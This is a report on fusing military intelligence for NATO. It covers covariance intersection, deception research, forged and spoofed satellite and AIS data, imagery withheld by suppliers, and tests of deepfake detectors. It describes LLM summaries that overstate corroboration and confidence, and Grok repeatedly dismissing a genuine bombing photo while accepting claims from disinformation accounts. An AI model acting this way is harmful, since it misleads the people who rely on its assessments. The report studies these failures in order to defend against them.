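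NATO analysts could easily count the same observation more than once, because allies may share an assessment while withholding the image behind it. A state could reduce this risk without releasing the image by attaching an identifier that shows only which assessments rest on the same original. An analyst could then count each observation only once, but could not subtract the shared information exactly.

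### Covariance intersection

In 1997, Julier and Uhlmann proposed a more cautious solution, called covariance intersection, for cases where nobody knows how far two estimates overlap. Forsling, Noack and Hendeby (2024), in *A Quarter Century of Covariance Intersection*, credit them with the method but note that its basic ideas had appeared earlier under the name "Gaussian intersection".

Let P₁ and P₂ be the variances of two estimates, where a variance is the square of a standard deviation. The usual formula for independent estimates adds their inverses:

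P⁻¹ = P₁⁻¹ + P₂⁻¹

Covariance intersection gives them weights that sum to 1:

P⁻¹ = w P₁⁻¹ + (1 − w) P₂⁻¹, with w between 0 and 1

The combined position, x, uses the same weights:

x = P (w P₁⁻¹ x₁ + (1 − w) P₂⁻¹ x₂)

For a position on a map, each P is a covariance matrix, a small table of the uncertainty in each direction and how the errors in different directions are related. Software usually chooses the w that makes the combined uncertainty smallest.

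Suppose two estimates each have a standard deviation of 10 metres, so both variances are 100. The usual formula gives 1/100 + 1/100 = 1/50, so the combined variance is 50 and the standard deviation is about 7.1 metres. Covariance intersection gives w/100 + (1 − w)/100 = 1/100 for any weight w, so the standard deviation stays at 10 metres. If the estimates are independent, 7.1 metres is correct and covariance intersection wastes information, but if one is a copy of the other, only 10 metres is correct. *Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics* (2026) describes the gap between two such results as the loss from not knowing the correlation, and as a reason to measure it.

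When two estimates concern a single quantity and one is more precise, covariance intersection keeps the more precise estimate and ignores the other, as Forsling and colleagues show. It is more useful when the estimates are uncertain in different directions. Suppose one sensor locates a ship with a standard deviation of 5 metres east to west and 50 metres north to south, and another does the reverse. With equal weights, covariance intersection gives about 7 metres in both directions. The formula for independent estimates would give 5 metres, but 7 is still much better than 50, and it is safe even if the two sensors' errors are related.

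*Minimum Covariance Bounds for the Fusion under Unknown Correlations* (Reinhardt, Noack and colleagues) proves that no other method gives a tighter guaranteed bound than covariance intersection when combining two estimates whose correlation is completely unknown. With three or more estimates, a tighter bound may exist. According to *State Estimation* (2026), the method's main drawback is that its results can be pessimistic, because it treats all the data as totally correlated.

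Complete ignorance of how estimates are related is unusual, however. Julier and Uhlmann suggest that each member of a network use the ordinary formula for its own measurements, which are known to be independent, and covariance intersection for estimates received from others. They also describe a "split" version for estimates that are partly independent and partly shared. A NATO headquarters could follow the same principle by giving full weight to a radar image it had just ordered and less to assessments already in circulation.

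The guarantee holds only if each estimate does not understate its own uncertainty. A spoofed AIS position that is 40 kilometres wrong but reported as accurate to 10 metres breaks this condition. Given two copies of that position, covariance intersection avoids treating the repetition as extra evidence, but it still returns the false position with a stated accuracy of 10 metres.

### When a language model writes the summary

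All these methods need numbers, and much of the material that NATO might fuse has none. A dock worker's post about a damaged ship, for example, includes no numerical estimate of its uncertainty. An LLM can translate the post, match a misspelt name to a vessel and compare the claim with a radar report. It can also process unanticipated kinds of report, whereas a conventional fusion program needs someone to define in advance what each observation would mean. This is a real advantage for unstructured material, and the neater arithmetic of conventional methods is not enough reason to give it up.

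An LLM's summary can hide the fact that several reports share one origin. Anyone using Bayes' rule has to decide how many likelihood ratios to multiply, and so has to consider whether the reports are independent. Asking an LLM to summarise three reports does not require that step. If the reports describe the same image in different words and languages, their text may not show the connection. The model might then write that "multiple sources confirm" the unit's presence, which is misleading because the several documents all rest on one image. If the search software also dropped the image's identifier, neither the model nor its reader can recover the link from the text.

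Calibrated uncertainty can disappear too. A source is calibrated if, for example, claims it gives an 80% chance turn out to be true about 80% of the time. An LLM can write "93%" or "very likely" without any calculation to justify it. Verbal estimates are ambiguous even when a person chooses them carefully. Heuer (1981), in *Strategic Deception and Counterdeception*, a study of the psychology of military deception, noted that expressions such as "probably" and "very likely" mean different things to different people. Theory shows that models can lose track of sources' shared origins or overstate their confidence, but tests are needed to measure how often current models do so.

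Explicit arithmetic also makes it easy to withdraw a report. If one of the three independent sensors proves faulty, the analyst divides the odds by 5 and the probability falls from 93% to 74%. With a prose summary, somebody has to find every sentence that relied on the report or generate the whole text again. By then, the commander may have read the first version, and a correction may not undo its influence. Heuer describes an experiment in which people tried to tell real suicide notes from fictitious ones and received random feedback on their performance. They kept their false impression of their ability even after the experimenters told them the feedback was random.

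A weakness of Bayes' rule is that somebody must supply the numbers. The invented example assumed a 10% chance of staging, but a real analyst might have no good basis for such a figure, and "51%" can make a guess look like a measurement. An analyst who works without numbers is still guessing. According to Heuer, when evidence is not fully reliable, people tend to either reject the source and ignore the report, or accept the source and treat a report that is 80% reliable as though it were certain.

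A sensible compromise would be for the LLM to list each claim with its stated origin, an analyst to check the origins, and ordinary software to do the multiplication. The LLM could still misread a report, but the analyst would have a list to check instead of a finished argument.

### Why more data need not defeat a deceiver

Zuber and Herr want NATO to combine more sources, but Heuer doubted that better collection would do much against deception. He summarised experiments in which extra information greatly increased people's confidence but generally did not make their judgments more accurate. People interpreted each new item in light of their existing beliefs, so they took it as confirmation. Heuer accepted that some new information is highly diagnostic, but thought a programme against deception should put analysis before collection.

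Deceivers can exploit this habit by telling people what they already expect to hear. British intelligence once tried to discredit a German agent it had turned, so that Germany would place more trust in its other double agents. The Germans kept believing he was loyal, however blatantly he behaved. Expectations help a deceiver because, under Bayes' rule, the same false report leaves a stronger belief in someone who already thought the claim likely. In the invented example, one false report raised a 10% belief to only 36%, but it would have raised a 50% belief to 83%.

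Heuer's main historical evidence comes from Barton Whaley, who studied 68 cases of strategic surprise or deception between 1914 and 1968. Deception succeeded in 91% of the cases where someone attempted it, and 79% of the cases exploited the victim's preconceptions. The 91% probably overstates how often deception succeeds in general, because historians are more likely to notice a famous surprise than a trick that failed quietly, and Heuer points out that successful deceptions are easier to remember. The more useful finding here is that some warning was available in every case, which shows that victims can have the right information and still be fooled.

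Telling analysts to be more suspicious is not an adequate answer.

Whaley also found ten cases in which detailed plans for an attack reached the enemy beforehand. The enemy believed all five sets of fabricated plans and dismissed four of the five genuine sets as fabrications. Ten cases are too few for a reliable rate, but they fit Heuer's argument that suspicious analysts often reject the wrong evidence, because evidence that contradicts their expectations looks false to them. A theory of deception is also very hard to disprove, since almost any fact can be made to fit it. In November 1977, Israeli military intelligence judged that President Sadat's announced visit to Jerusalem was most likely a cover for an Egyptian attack.

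Heuer recommends that analysts write down several hypotheses, some with deception and some without, and ask how well each item of evidence distinguishes between them, which is what a likelihood ratio measures. He also recommends asking what they would expect to observe under each hypothesis and whether any of it is missing. For problems too large for one person, he suggests assigning staff to argue that deception is under way. He does not report tests of these suggestions. Most of his evidence comes from laboratory psychology, and he acknowledges that it is hard to prove that a particular bias caused a particular intelligence failure.

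### What an independent sensor adds

Heuer also offers a partial reply when he endorses the old maxim that a deceiver should control as many of the target's channels as possible, so that little contradictory evidence gets through. Every new kind of sensor adds a channel for the deceiver to control. A plywood launcher may be enough to fool a camera, but a decoy may need metal surfaces to fool a radar. It needs heat to fool a thermal sensor, and a transmitter that sends the right signals at plausible times to fool a radio receiver. The false signs must also agree with one another.

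This takes money and skilled people, so an adversary should be able to stage fewer sites convincingly. In the invented example, cutting the chance of staging from 10% to 1% raised the analyst's maximum confidence from 53% to 92%. Adding different kinds of sensors can therefore make even the older sensors' reports more believable, if the adversary knows about the new ones or has to allow for them.

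Buying the same kind of image from ten companies gives much less protection against deception, because a dummy that fools one camera will probably fool the rest. More frequent photographs help somewhat, since one might show soldiers putting up the dummy. But the number of suppliers matters less than whether a new source would detect something an adversary could not fake along with everything else.

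Analysts can also misjudge whether sources are independent. If there is an even chance that the adversary has fooled the fourth sensor as well, its positive report raises the probability from 51% to 64% instead of 84%.

An independent sensor is just as valuable when it finds nothing. If the radio receiver in the example reports no unit, the probability falls from 51% to about 20%. An analyst who had ruled out deception would start at 93% and still be at 77% after the same result, and might dismiss it as a fault in the receiver. Whaley's cases suggest that good warnings are often dismissed this way. Before the fourth sensor collects anything, the analyst could write down how far a negative result would lower the estimate, which would make that result harder to explain away.

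## Recorded cases of faked, spoofed and withheld data

The result of the worked example depended on how often an adversary deceives, which no sensor can measure. Public cases do not reveal this rate either, but they show where data go wrong. People have forged images, sent false signals to working receivers and built scenes for working cameras to photograph. Suppliers have withheld images, and at least one sold an image with a military site missing.

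### Forged images

In the first days of the war that began with the US and Israeli attack on Iran on 28 February 2026, the Tehran Times posted two satellite pictures on X. The newspaper, an English-language daily aligned with the Iranian state, presented them as an American radar in Qatar before and after an Iranian drone destroyed it. DW's *Fact check* (2026) identified the site as a US naval base in Manama, Bahrain. The "before" picture is a genuine Google Earth image from 10 February 2025, and the "after" picture is an AI-generated version of the same scene in which some buildings have a different shape.

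Fact-checkers exposed the pictures as fake within about three days. The AI Incident Database's *Tehran Times* dates the incident to 28 February. On 3 March, Summers (2026), in *Fake footage of US-Iran war floods social media*, identified the site as the base of the US Fifth Fleet and noted that BBC Verify and another fact-checking team, Misbar, had already debunked the pictures. Google's detection tool found SynthID, an invisible watermark that Google adds to images from its own AI models. AFP, in a report carried by the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, pointed out that a row of cars stood in identical positions in both pictures, which is unlikely in photographs taken before and after an attack.

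The people deceived were social media users. The newspaper's post drew over 950,000 views, and AFP reported that the picture was viewed millions of times in total as it spread in several languages, though view counts do not show whether people believed it.

Much of the story around the forgery was true. Iran did attack the base in Bahrain, and genuine Planet and Airbus images published by the New York Times show damage there. Summers adds that Reuters' satellite images show damage to the white dome that appears in the forgery. Al Jazeera had reported that two ballistic missiles hit Al Udeid, the American base in Qatar that many of the posts named. An analyst who checked only whether Iran had struck a US base in the Gulf would have found good support for the fake picture, as would an LLM that searched the news. To detect the forgery, someone had to identify the buildings in the picture and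 compare them with another image.

Iranian state media also published genuine pictures. *Blind Spots* (Columbia Journalism Review, 2026) describes how Washington Post reporters used Iranian satellite images to look for damage to US bases. They laid the images over the most recent Planet pictures they could get and over lower-resolution ones from Copernicus, the European Union's Earth observation programme. *The Gulf states did not buy imagery independence* (Kelevitch, 2026) reports that they identified the locations of 128 images and checked 109 against Copernicus. The comparison suggested that the Iranian images were legitimate. The Post found 217 damaged or destroyed structures and 11 damaged or destroyed pieces of equipment at 15 US military sites, far more than officials had acknowledged.

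Rejecting everything from Iranian state media would have excluded the forgery but also most of this evidence. NATO doctrine avoids this by grading the source and the information separately. The Iranian images were still selective. The reporters found ten more damaged structures in older Planet imagery that Iran's pictures did not show.

Another fake image showed what looked like a strike on the painted outline of an aircraft at an Iranian airfield, suggesting that the attackers had wasted a missile on a decoy. Tal Hagin, an information warfare analyst, noticed that the coordinates printed on it were gibberish, and AFP found a SynthID watermark. Fact Crescendo's *Iran Did Not Confirm Painted Aircraft Decoys in Viral “Satellite” Images* found the same watermark in two pictures of painted aircraft, and no evidence for some captions' claim that Iran had confirmed the tactic. Neither account gives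 the time between the first post and its exposure.

During a militant attack on the airport at Niamey, the capital of Niger, pictures spread online that appeared to show the main civilian terminal on fire. Vantor, the American satellite company formerly called Maxar, compared them with its own imagery. Its spokesman, Tomi Maxted, told AFP that this helped confirm that the pictures were fake and almost certainly AI-generated. A supplier has an interest in publicizing such cases, but the check is strong because a burning terminal should be visible from orbit. It works only if a satellite photographed the right place soon enough and the satellite's owner is willing to release the image.

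Images can be faked without AI. In May 2025, during the fighting between India and Pakistan, an image appeared to show damage from a Pakistani strike on India's Adampur airbase. Damien Symon, an imagery analyst, compared it with recent images and found that it was doctored. *OSINT Field Notes #13* (Strick, 2026) pairs this case with one from 2014, in which Russian state television broadcast a fabricated picture of a fighter jet firing at Malaysia Airlines flight MH17. Analysts soon identified that picture as fake, and the investigative group Bellingcat published an account the same month.

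### Forged and careless sources

Some forgers impersonate the data supplier as well as faking the image. An X account opened in January 2026 used the stolen logo of MizarVision, a Shanghai company that analyses satellite images, and posted an image of smoke over Qatar's Ras Laffan refinery. DW's fact-checkers noticed that all the plumes were at nearly the same stage, which suggested that someone had copied one plume several times. MizarVision had already announced in February that every X account under its name was an impostor, so viewers could have identified the account as fake without analysing the image.

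Professional buyers have also accepted images that were very likely AI-generated. An Iranian photographer admitted passing on images from a platform of Iran's Revolutionary Guards without labelling them, according to The Decoder's *AI-generated war footage is going viral while real satellite imagery disappears*. The agency SalamPix supplied the photos, and the French agency Abaca Press passed them into German picture databases. Der Spiegel later removed several that were very likely AI-generated. Other affected outlets included Die Zeit, Stern and the broadcaster WDR. These were news photographs, not satellite images, but the supply chain resembles a military purchase more closely than a post on X does. The editors had bought from an established supplier, which had bought from another, and each could assume that somebody earlier had checked the images.

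True information is sometimes wrongly dismissed too. EBU's *AI on the frontlines* describes how X users asked Grok, the platform's built-in chatbot, about a genuine photograph of a bombed school in Minab, Iran, and Grok replied that the picture was old. It repeated the error for hours and accepted messages from disinformation accounts that offered no evidence. Similarly, the victims in Whaley's historical cases dismissed most of the genuine attack plans.

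### False positions

Ships, aircraft and drones find their position with global navigation satellite systems (GNSS), such as GPS. The signals are very weak by the time they reach the ground, so a nearby transmitter can easily interfere with them. Jamming overwhelms the signals with noise, and the user can usually see that the receiver has lost its position. Spoofing imitates the signals, so the receiver calculates a false position and may give no warning.

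Zuber and Herr report that jamming affected 85% of flights into and out of Estonia, and that interference cases in Poland rose 43%, from 1,908 in October 2024 to 2,732 in January 2025. They call the Polish cases incidents, but the EU Council document they cite counted unique aircraft identifiers per month, so an aircraft that met interference ten times in January would apparently count once. The figures indicate how common interference is, but not how many crews or analysts believed a false position, and jamming may not have produced any false positions.

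GNSS interference can corrupt other kinds of data. A ship's AIS transponder normally takes its position from a GNSS receiver, so one spoofing transmitter on shore can falsify the tracks of many ships without their crews' involvement. The false positions may mislead the crews before anyone else. In May 2025 the container ship MSC Antonia ran aground in the Red Sea near Jeddah, and the maritime data company Windward attributed the accident to GPS interference.

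Other crews falsify their own positions. Scientific American's *War is getting harder to hide from space* describes ships that switch off AIS or broadcast a false location. HawkEye 360, from which Luxembourg is buying data for NATO, can locate such ships by their radar signals. Its 30 satellites pass over most places about once an hour, so a mismatch with AIS might be found the same day. An imaging satellite can then identify the ship. CJR reports that Planet's daily images helped Bellingcat track ships that were smuggling stolen grain and often hid or falsified their AIS positions.

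A forger can create an AIS track without a ship, because the messages carry no proof of who sent them and public tracking websites collect them from many volunteers' receivers. On the night of 18 June 2021, AIS data appeared to show the British destroyer HMS Defender and the Dutch frigate Evertsen leaving Odesa and sailing almost to the entrance of Sevastopol, Russia's main naval base in the Black Sea. Webcams showed both ships still in harbour at Odesa. The naval analyst H. I. Sutton published the discrepancy within three days. Later that summer Bjorn Bergman, an analyst of ship-tracking data, identified false tracks for nearly a hundred warships. He found only empty sea in satellite images of some of the reported positions, but could not establish who had made the tracks.

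These tracks might have persuaded the public, or a government looking for a pretext, that NATO was provoking Russia. They were unlikely to fool the Russian navy, which could watch the entrance to its own port. But as in Bahrain, real events came close to the faked ones. On 23 June the real Defender sailed past Crimea through waters that Russia claims, and Russia said it had fired warning shots. A week later, an analyst who searched for reports of the Defender near Crimea would have found true and false ones only days apart.

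### Real pictures of staged scenes

Russia and Ukraine have both used inflatable and wooden tanks to fool sensors, and Russia has painted exact silhouettes of its bombers onto runways, according to Scientific American. These decoys are meant to deceive the other side's image analysts and drone crews, along with any software that marks targets for them. The magazine does not report how often the decoys worked or how long they lasted.

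A forgery check would not expose a wooden tank, just as it would not expose the decoy ship over the cable, because the picture itself is genuine. A complete provenance record would only make the picture more credible.

When analysts detect a decoy, it is usually because it doesn't behave like the real object. A painted bomber has no height, so it casts no shadow, and a series of pictures over several weeks would show that it never moves. A single image taken at noon, when shadows are short, gives an analyst much less evidence. An army could also buy commercial images of its own decoys and correct what looks wrong before the enemy notices.

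Iran uses similar methods. Fact Crescendo, drawing on the International Institute for Strategic Studies and Defence Blog, lists camouflage, mobile launchers, underground sites and decoys among the ways Iran protects its missile forces, and mentions past reports that Iran staged some of the "targets" that attackers struck. This is partly why the fake picture of a painted aircraft was plausible. An analyst could believe the fake because the tactic is real, or stop looking for decoys after learning that the picture was fake.

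Staging can also exploit satellites' predictable orbits. A launcher crew that knows when a satellite will pass can stay in a tunnel until it has gone, leaving the satellite with an authentic picture of an empty road. Mobile launchers and underground sites suit this method, although neither Fact Crescendo nor Scientific American documents a specific movement in Iran or Ukraine timed to a satellite's pass.

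Commercial satellites are making such timing harder. Vantor's ten satellites can revisit a high-priority site 15 times a day. Igor Morić, a researcher at Princeton University, calculates that all commercial satellites together could photograph every place on Earth every few hours. But that would require many companies to point their satellites at the same places and share the results, and even a gap of an hour or two may be long enough to drive a launcher out and back. Morić also describes Russia using its knowledge of satellites to show off a real new bomber, which it left outside long enough for American satellites to photograph it well.

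### When a supplier withholds images

On 6 March 2026, a week into the war with Iran, Planet began delaying the release of new images of the Gulf states, Iraq and nearby conflict zones by four days. Al-Monitor (2026) reported that the delay did not cover Iran and that the company did not say whether the US government had asked for it. Planet then extended the delay to 14 days and added all of Iran and nearby allied bases, in a notice that CBS News' *Satellite companies curb access to Mideast imagery* (2026) dates to 9 March and CJR to 11 March. Planet said it had consulted experts inside and outside government and wanted to stop adversaries from using its images to target "allied and NATO-partner personnel and civilians". According to The Spokesman-Review's *Satellite companies restrict access to Middle East imagery amid Iran war*, both Planet and Vantor, which had its own limits in place,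 denied that any government had ordered them to act.

Planet changed its account on 4 April, telling customers that the US government had asked all satellite image providers to withhold pictures of the conflict region indefinitely and that it would comply, retroactively to 9 March. *Satellite firm Planet Labs to indefinitely withhold Iran war images* (Shakil, 2026) also reported that Vantor said the government had not contacted it. The Pentagon declined to comment.

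These accounts are partly consistent, since consulting officials in March is not the same as obeying an order, and Planet's April email describes the government's request as voluntary. But Planet wrote that the government had asked every provider, and Vantor said it had heard nothing. Public statements do not establish whether Planet was mistaken about its competitors, Vantor was using a narrow definition of contact, or the request reached Vantor later.

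US licences for imaging satellites include "shutter control", which lets the government order a company to withhold images for national security. CJR reports that the government has never formally invoked this power. Since a rule change in 2020, any such restriction must cover the smallest area for the shortest time necessary. These limits do not protect customers when a company voluntarily complies with a request to withhold images.

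Reports also conflict on when the restrictions ended, or whether they did. On 5 July SatNews (2026) reported that Planet had quietly restored its Middle East archive, but quoted neither the company nor a notice to customers. In November *US blocks satellite imagery to conceal the impact of its strikes* (Abdel-Ghani, 2026) summarised a New York Times report that restrictions had spread across wide areas of the Gulf, Gaza and Lebanon. On 2 December NEWSru.co.il's *Коммерческие спутниковые компании ограничивают съемку Ближнего Востока* (2026), also citing the New York Times, reported that companies were limiting access after requests from the US government, their largest customer. Planet may have reopened only part of the archive in July, or closed it again later. Restrictions were in force in early December, and the House Intelligence Committee had asked for a plan to regulate the industry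 more closely.

Planet's stated reason is plausible, since Iran was firing at American bases. But CJR found no evidence that Iran had used pictures from any US company, and Iran had other sources, including its own satellite data. Sam Lair, a researcher at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, said that a two-week delay solved the targeting problem but that he was not sure the indefinite hold did. He suspected that the real motive was embarrassment over what the pictures had shown, though this has not been confirmed.

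The restrictions affected journalists and researchers most. GIJN's *Satellite Companies Restrict Journalists’ Access to Images from the Iran War* (2026) quotes Carlos Gonzalez, Bellingcat's head of research, as saying that the two-week delay mainly affected how certain his team could be at short notice. Investigators turned to Airbus, Copernicus and radar data and could still learn a good deal, but more slowly and in less detail.

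The missing images may also have helped forgers, as several commentators argue, but only with later fakes. Fact-checkers had exposed the Tehran Times picture three days before Planet's first delay.

### Whether military customers kept access

The restrictions probably did not cut off the US armed forces. According to SatNews, Planet kept taking and storing satellite images but used software to hide them from ordinary users. In its April email, Planet allowed releases for "urgent, mission-critical requirements", and a measure meant to protect allied troops would make little sense if it denied images to their commanders. Vantor's controls likewise limit who may order or buy images of certain areas, which implies that some customers still can.

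Planet supplies both APSS and SINBAD, but its public statements mention neither, so it is unclear what NATO received. NATO may have had full access throughout, or it may have had to apply case by case, as a newspaper would. NATO should be able to find out easily, and its access terms would be worth writing into the next contract.

An army at war can lose access to commercial satellite images, as Ukraine did in March 2025. After President Trump paused intelligence and aid to Ukraine, the United States temporarily suspended the country's access to unclassified images that the US government had bought. Nobody was deceived, because Ukraine knew at once that the images had stopped. The companies' satellites were working normally, but Ukraine's access depended on a contract held by Washington. CJR reports that Vantor afterwards saw more interest from governments in having their own satellite capabilities.

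NATO signed its own contract with Planet, which protects it from that failure but gives less protection against a request from Washington to the company, like the one that affected Planet's customers in April 2026. Zuber and Herr argue for redundancy, which suggests using a second supplier, ideally in another country. Yet Kelevitch claims that by mid-July 2026 the EU's export controls had also delayed images of the Gulf of Oman after a formal diplomatic approach from the United States. This is one commentator's account, with few details. If it is right, an American and a European supplier could both withhold images for the same reason, and NATO should not count them as independent.

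A gap in the images can also make monitoring software misleading. A system such as SINBAD compares new pictures with old ones, so it cannot report a change when no new picture arrives. An officer who sees no alerts might conclude that a garrison was quiet when nobody had photographed it for two weeks. According to SatNews, Planet replaced the hidden images with notices. These would prevent this mistake if they reached the analyst. Any platform that passes on only the alerts should show the date of the last usable image beside each site.

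### When a supplier alters images

An altered image is more dangerous than a missing one because the customer does not know to look elsewhere. The clearest case involves Volkel Air Base, a NATO base in the Netherlands where the United States stores nuclear bombs. In *Nukes in Europe*, Kristensen (2013), a researcher at the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), describes looking for a picture of the base and finding that Google Earth showed it only as a blur. The Dutch defence ministry told him that an old law required aerial photographs to obscure military and royal sites, and that the company Aerodata sanitised its images before Google received them.

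He then bought a high-resolution image from AeroGRID, a company partly owned by Aerodata. It seemed to show the whole base. On closer examination, he found that someone had covered a weapons storage area with trees and fields and drawn forest roads to connect to access roads that would otherwise have ended abruptly. AeroGRID had not told him about the alterations. A Bing Maps image and a 1999 Dutch military map both showed the storage area clearly.

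Kristensen was a paying customer who knew the base well and suspected censorship. Someone who ordered the same picture to count buildings would have had little reason to doubt it. Kristensen does not say how long AeroGRID had been selling the picture or who else had bought it. By the time he published, Bing had replaced the image that exposed the alteration with one that also lacked the storage area. An analyst who compares suppliers this way needs to keep old images, because the unaltered copy may disappear.

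Later examples are cruder. In August 2026 the Finnish broadcaster Yle reported that Yandex Maps, a Russian service, had hidden a military site near St Petersburg under patches of copied trees. Strick points out that the repeated pattern made the edit obvious and that other companies' images showed the buildings underneath. He adds that a less repetitive edit, perhaps made with generative AI, would be harder to spot from the image alone. Blurring can even help an adversary, as when Yandex revealed the locations of more than 300 military sites in Israel and Turkey by blurring them.

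Kristensen ran into a NATO member's law protecting a NATO base. A commercial image can therefore be false without any hostile act, and the ally responsible may regard the change as routine security. NATO headquarters would rarely need a commercial image to find out what is at Volkel, but training or testing a model on such images could lead it to classify a guarded storage area as woodland. A buyer cannot correct for alterations that the supplier does not disclose.

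### Why the cases give no success rate

Nearly all these fakes targeted the public, and people with ordinary internet access exposed them. FAS's *Google Introduces Deepfake Satellite Imagery* (2026), a response to an image generator that Google Earth briefly offered in July, argues that altered pictures would not fool another country's military intelligence but could seriously mislead analysts who depend on public platforms. This judgment is reasonable for a state with its own satellites but less reassuring for NATO, which owns none of the satellites in APSS and whose staff can view social media reports alongside military data in MSS NATO.

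Successful deception of an intelligence service seldom becomes public. The victim may not know about it, and if it finds out, it has reasons to keep quiet. The deceiver may also want to use the same method again. According to The Decoder, The New York Times counted more than 110 AI-generated images and videos about the Iran war in the war's first two weeks. The count includes only detected fakes, and most of them were not satellite images.

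Whaley's 91% probably overstates how often deception succeeds, but a success rate calculated from these exposed fakes would be far too low, because fact-checkers publish the deceptions that failed. The average time to discovery would also be too low, because it leaves out forgeries that nobody has found yet and counts only exposed ones such as the Tehran Times picture, which lasted about three days.

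## Tests of tools that detect faked satellite images

Fact-checkers usually exposed wartime forgeries by comparing them with another picture of the same place. A headquarters that receives many images a day cannot check them all this way, so it would need software to pick out the suspicious ones.

Researchers test these tools on two tasks. Detection means deciding whether an image is real or fake, and localisation means marking the pixels that someone changed.

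Localisation matters because an adversary's most useful forgery may be almost entirely genuine. Anyone can check an invented city against a map, but a real photograph of an airfield with one aircraft added will match the map, older images and whatever else the analyst knows about the place. Geoawesome's *Satellite Deepfakes Need More Than a “Real or Fake” Label* (2026) points out that an object of a few dozen pixels could alter an assessment while more than 99% of the image remains authentic. If software labels the whole picture "fake", the analyst still has to find the aircraft, and may discard a good image of the rest of the base.

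*Towards a Satellite Image Manipulation and Deepfake Localization Benchmark Dataset* (Arndt, Varshney and colleagues, 2026) describes a small test set for this problem, built at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a US government research centre. It contains 30 genuine images and 30 altered ones. The researchers pasted random patches into ten of the altered images, placed objects such as cars and helipads in another ten by hand, and used AI to insert content into the rest. They also matched the scale, so that an inserted aircraft would not be longer than its runway. The smallest patches were 16 pixels square, or 5 to 16 metres across at the source collection's resolutions, which is roughly the size of a truck. In the collection's largest images, such a patch would cover about 0.0015% of the picture.

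### What detectors look for

Detectors for faked satellite images rely partly on high-level features, meaning what the scene shows. For example, a road may stop abruptly, shadows may be inconsistent, or the same clump of trees may appear twice. To detect such features, developers often train a small classifier on the output of a large model already trained on millions of ordinary pictures.

Other detectors look for traces that people cannot easily see. Cameras leave characteristic noise across a picture, so a patch from another camera's picture may not match its surroundings. Many AI generators enlarge a small image in stages, which can leave patterns in the fine detail. Software can find these patterns by analysing the image's frequencies, meaning how much of it is broad shapes and how much is fine, repeating texture. Geoawesome notes that cropping, recompressing or screenshotting an image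 can remove these traces.

If an image's metadata states when and where the satellite took it, an analyst can also calculate the sun's position and check whether the shadows fit. But someone who edits a genuine file can leave its metadata unchanged, so consistent metadata does not show that the pixels are untouched.

### High scores on old forgeries

Research on detecting faked satellite images grew quickly after Bo Zhao and colleagues published a study of such images in 2021. According to GIJN, they adapted an AI method previously used to manipulate other kinds of digital files. Their dataset contains 4,032 real images and 4,032 fakes made with CycleGAN, an early image generator.

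Detectors soon did well on such images. Yerzhanuly (2025), in *Deepfake Geography*, trained two kinds of neural network on Zhao's images and a larger collection. One classified 95% of the test images correctly and the other 87%. The weaker network sometimes mistook real images of deserts and cloudy seas for fakes because they had little structure. All the test images came from the same two collections as the training images, and the fakes came from older generators.

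Later tests show that detectors with such scores can do much worse on other datasets. In *GDD* (Arndt, Dias and colleagues, 2026), five detectors trained only on Zhao's dataset scored between 0.98 and 1.00 on other images from it, but averaged 0.60 on three newer or larger datasets. Each score is the average of a detector's accuracy on real images and its accuracy on fakes, so guessing would give 0.50. The detectors had evidently learned to recognise features specific to one generator's images.

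### The Geospatial Deepfakes Dataset

Arndt and colleagues, also at Oak Ridge, built the Geospatial Deepfakes Dataset to measure this weakness. It has 18,410 images: 8,500 real, 7,500 wholly generated and 2,410 partly altered. The real images come from six public collections of satellite and aerial photographs. The wholly generated ones come from eight recent generators, including general-purpose models such as Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Flux2 and others specialised in satellite scenes.

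The team trained five detectors on real images from three of the collections and fakes from five of the generators, then tested them under three conditions. The first used new images from the same collections and generators. The second used the same collections but fakes from the other three generators. The third used collections and generators that were both new to the detectors.

| Detector | Familiar collections and generators | New generators | New collections and generators | Real / fake accuracy in the last condition |
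|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3-sup | 0.99 | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.93 / 0.72 |
| AIDE | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.82 / 0.79 |
| SimLBR | 0.94 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.79 / 0.78 |
| Co-Spy | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.69 | 0.54 / 0.83 |
| UnivFD | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.68 / 0.72 |

Three detectors that scored between 0.94 and 0.99 on familiar material scored between 0.79 and 0.82 on entirely new material. Co-Spy fell further, to 0.69, because it labelled almost half the unfamiliar genuine images as fake. UnivFD scored poorly throughout.

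Even an average of about 0.8 overstates how well the detectors would work against a forger who can choose his tools. DINOv3-sup, which had the best overall score in the hardest condition, caught 324 of 333 fakes from Stable Diffusion 3.5 but only 101 of 333 from RSPaint, a model that edits satellite images. The other four detectors caught between 47% and 58% of the RSPaint fakes. A forger with access to the same public detectors could try several generators and publish whichever image passed.

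Detectors also flag genuine images as fake, which is just as much of a problem. The hardest collection was OrbitalNet, where AIDE flagged 100 of 333 real images and Co-Spy flagged 272. Its images come from the same four satellites as two of the training collections, so a detector trained on a satellite's images may still misjudge others from it. Many of the difficult images showed cloud, low contrast or empty land. Increasing the contrast reduced AIDE's false alarms from 100 to 81 but raised those of DINOv3-sup from 40 to 44.

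For detectors tested on unfamiliar datasets, the variety of training images seems to matter more than the number. Detectors trained on RSFAKE-1M, a collection of a million images, averaged 0.63 on other datasets, while those trained on the Oak Ridge set averaged 0.71 with about 2% as many images. The comparison is slightly uneven because each group faced a different mix of test sets, and the team had an interest in its own dataset doing well.

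### Finding the altered pixels

To test localisation, the Oak Ridge team used the F1 score to compare the area each model marked with the area that had been altered. The score combines the share of marked pixels that were altered with the share of altered pixels that the model marked, and it is 1 when the two areas match exactly.

With no satellite training, one model, TruFor, scored 0.620 on the Oak Ridge images. After training on an older satellite dataset, it scored 0.951 on that dataset but only 0.266 on the Oak Ridge images, so the training had made it considerably worse at finding other kinds of edit. In most of the older dataset's fakes, software had blanked out random areas and tried to restore what was there, whereas a forger would want to add or remove something. Retraining TruFor on Oak Ridge images raised its score on them to 0.795.

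Retraining on the new set did not produce a general solution either, as the retrained model scored 0.411 on the older dataset, below the off-the-shelf version's 0.486. The 0.795 was also measured only on familiar collections and types of manipulation, because the Oak Ridge set does not test localisation on unfamiliar ones.

The retrained model performed worst on objects copied from one part of an image to another, scoring 0.641, probably because the copied pixels have the same noise, lighting and resolution as their new surroundings. Copying is also an easy way to make four parked bombers look like eight, or to cover a bunker with trees from the next field.

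### How many alarms would be false

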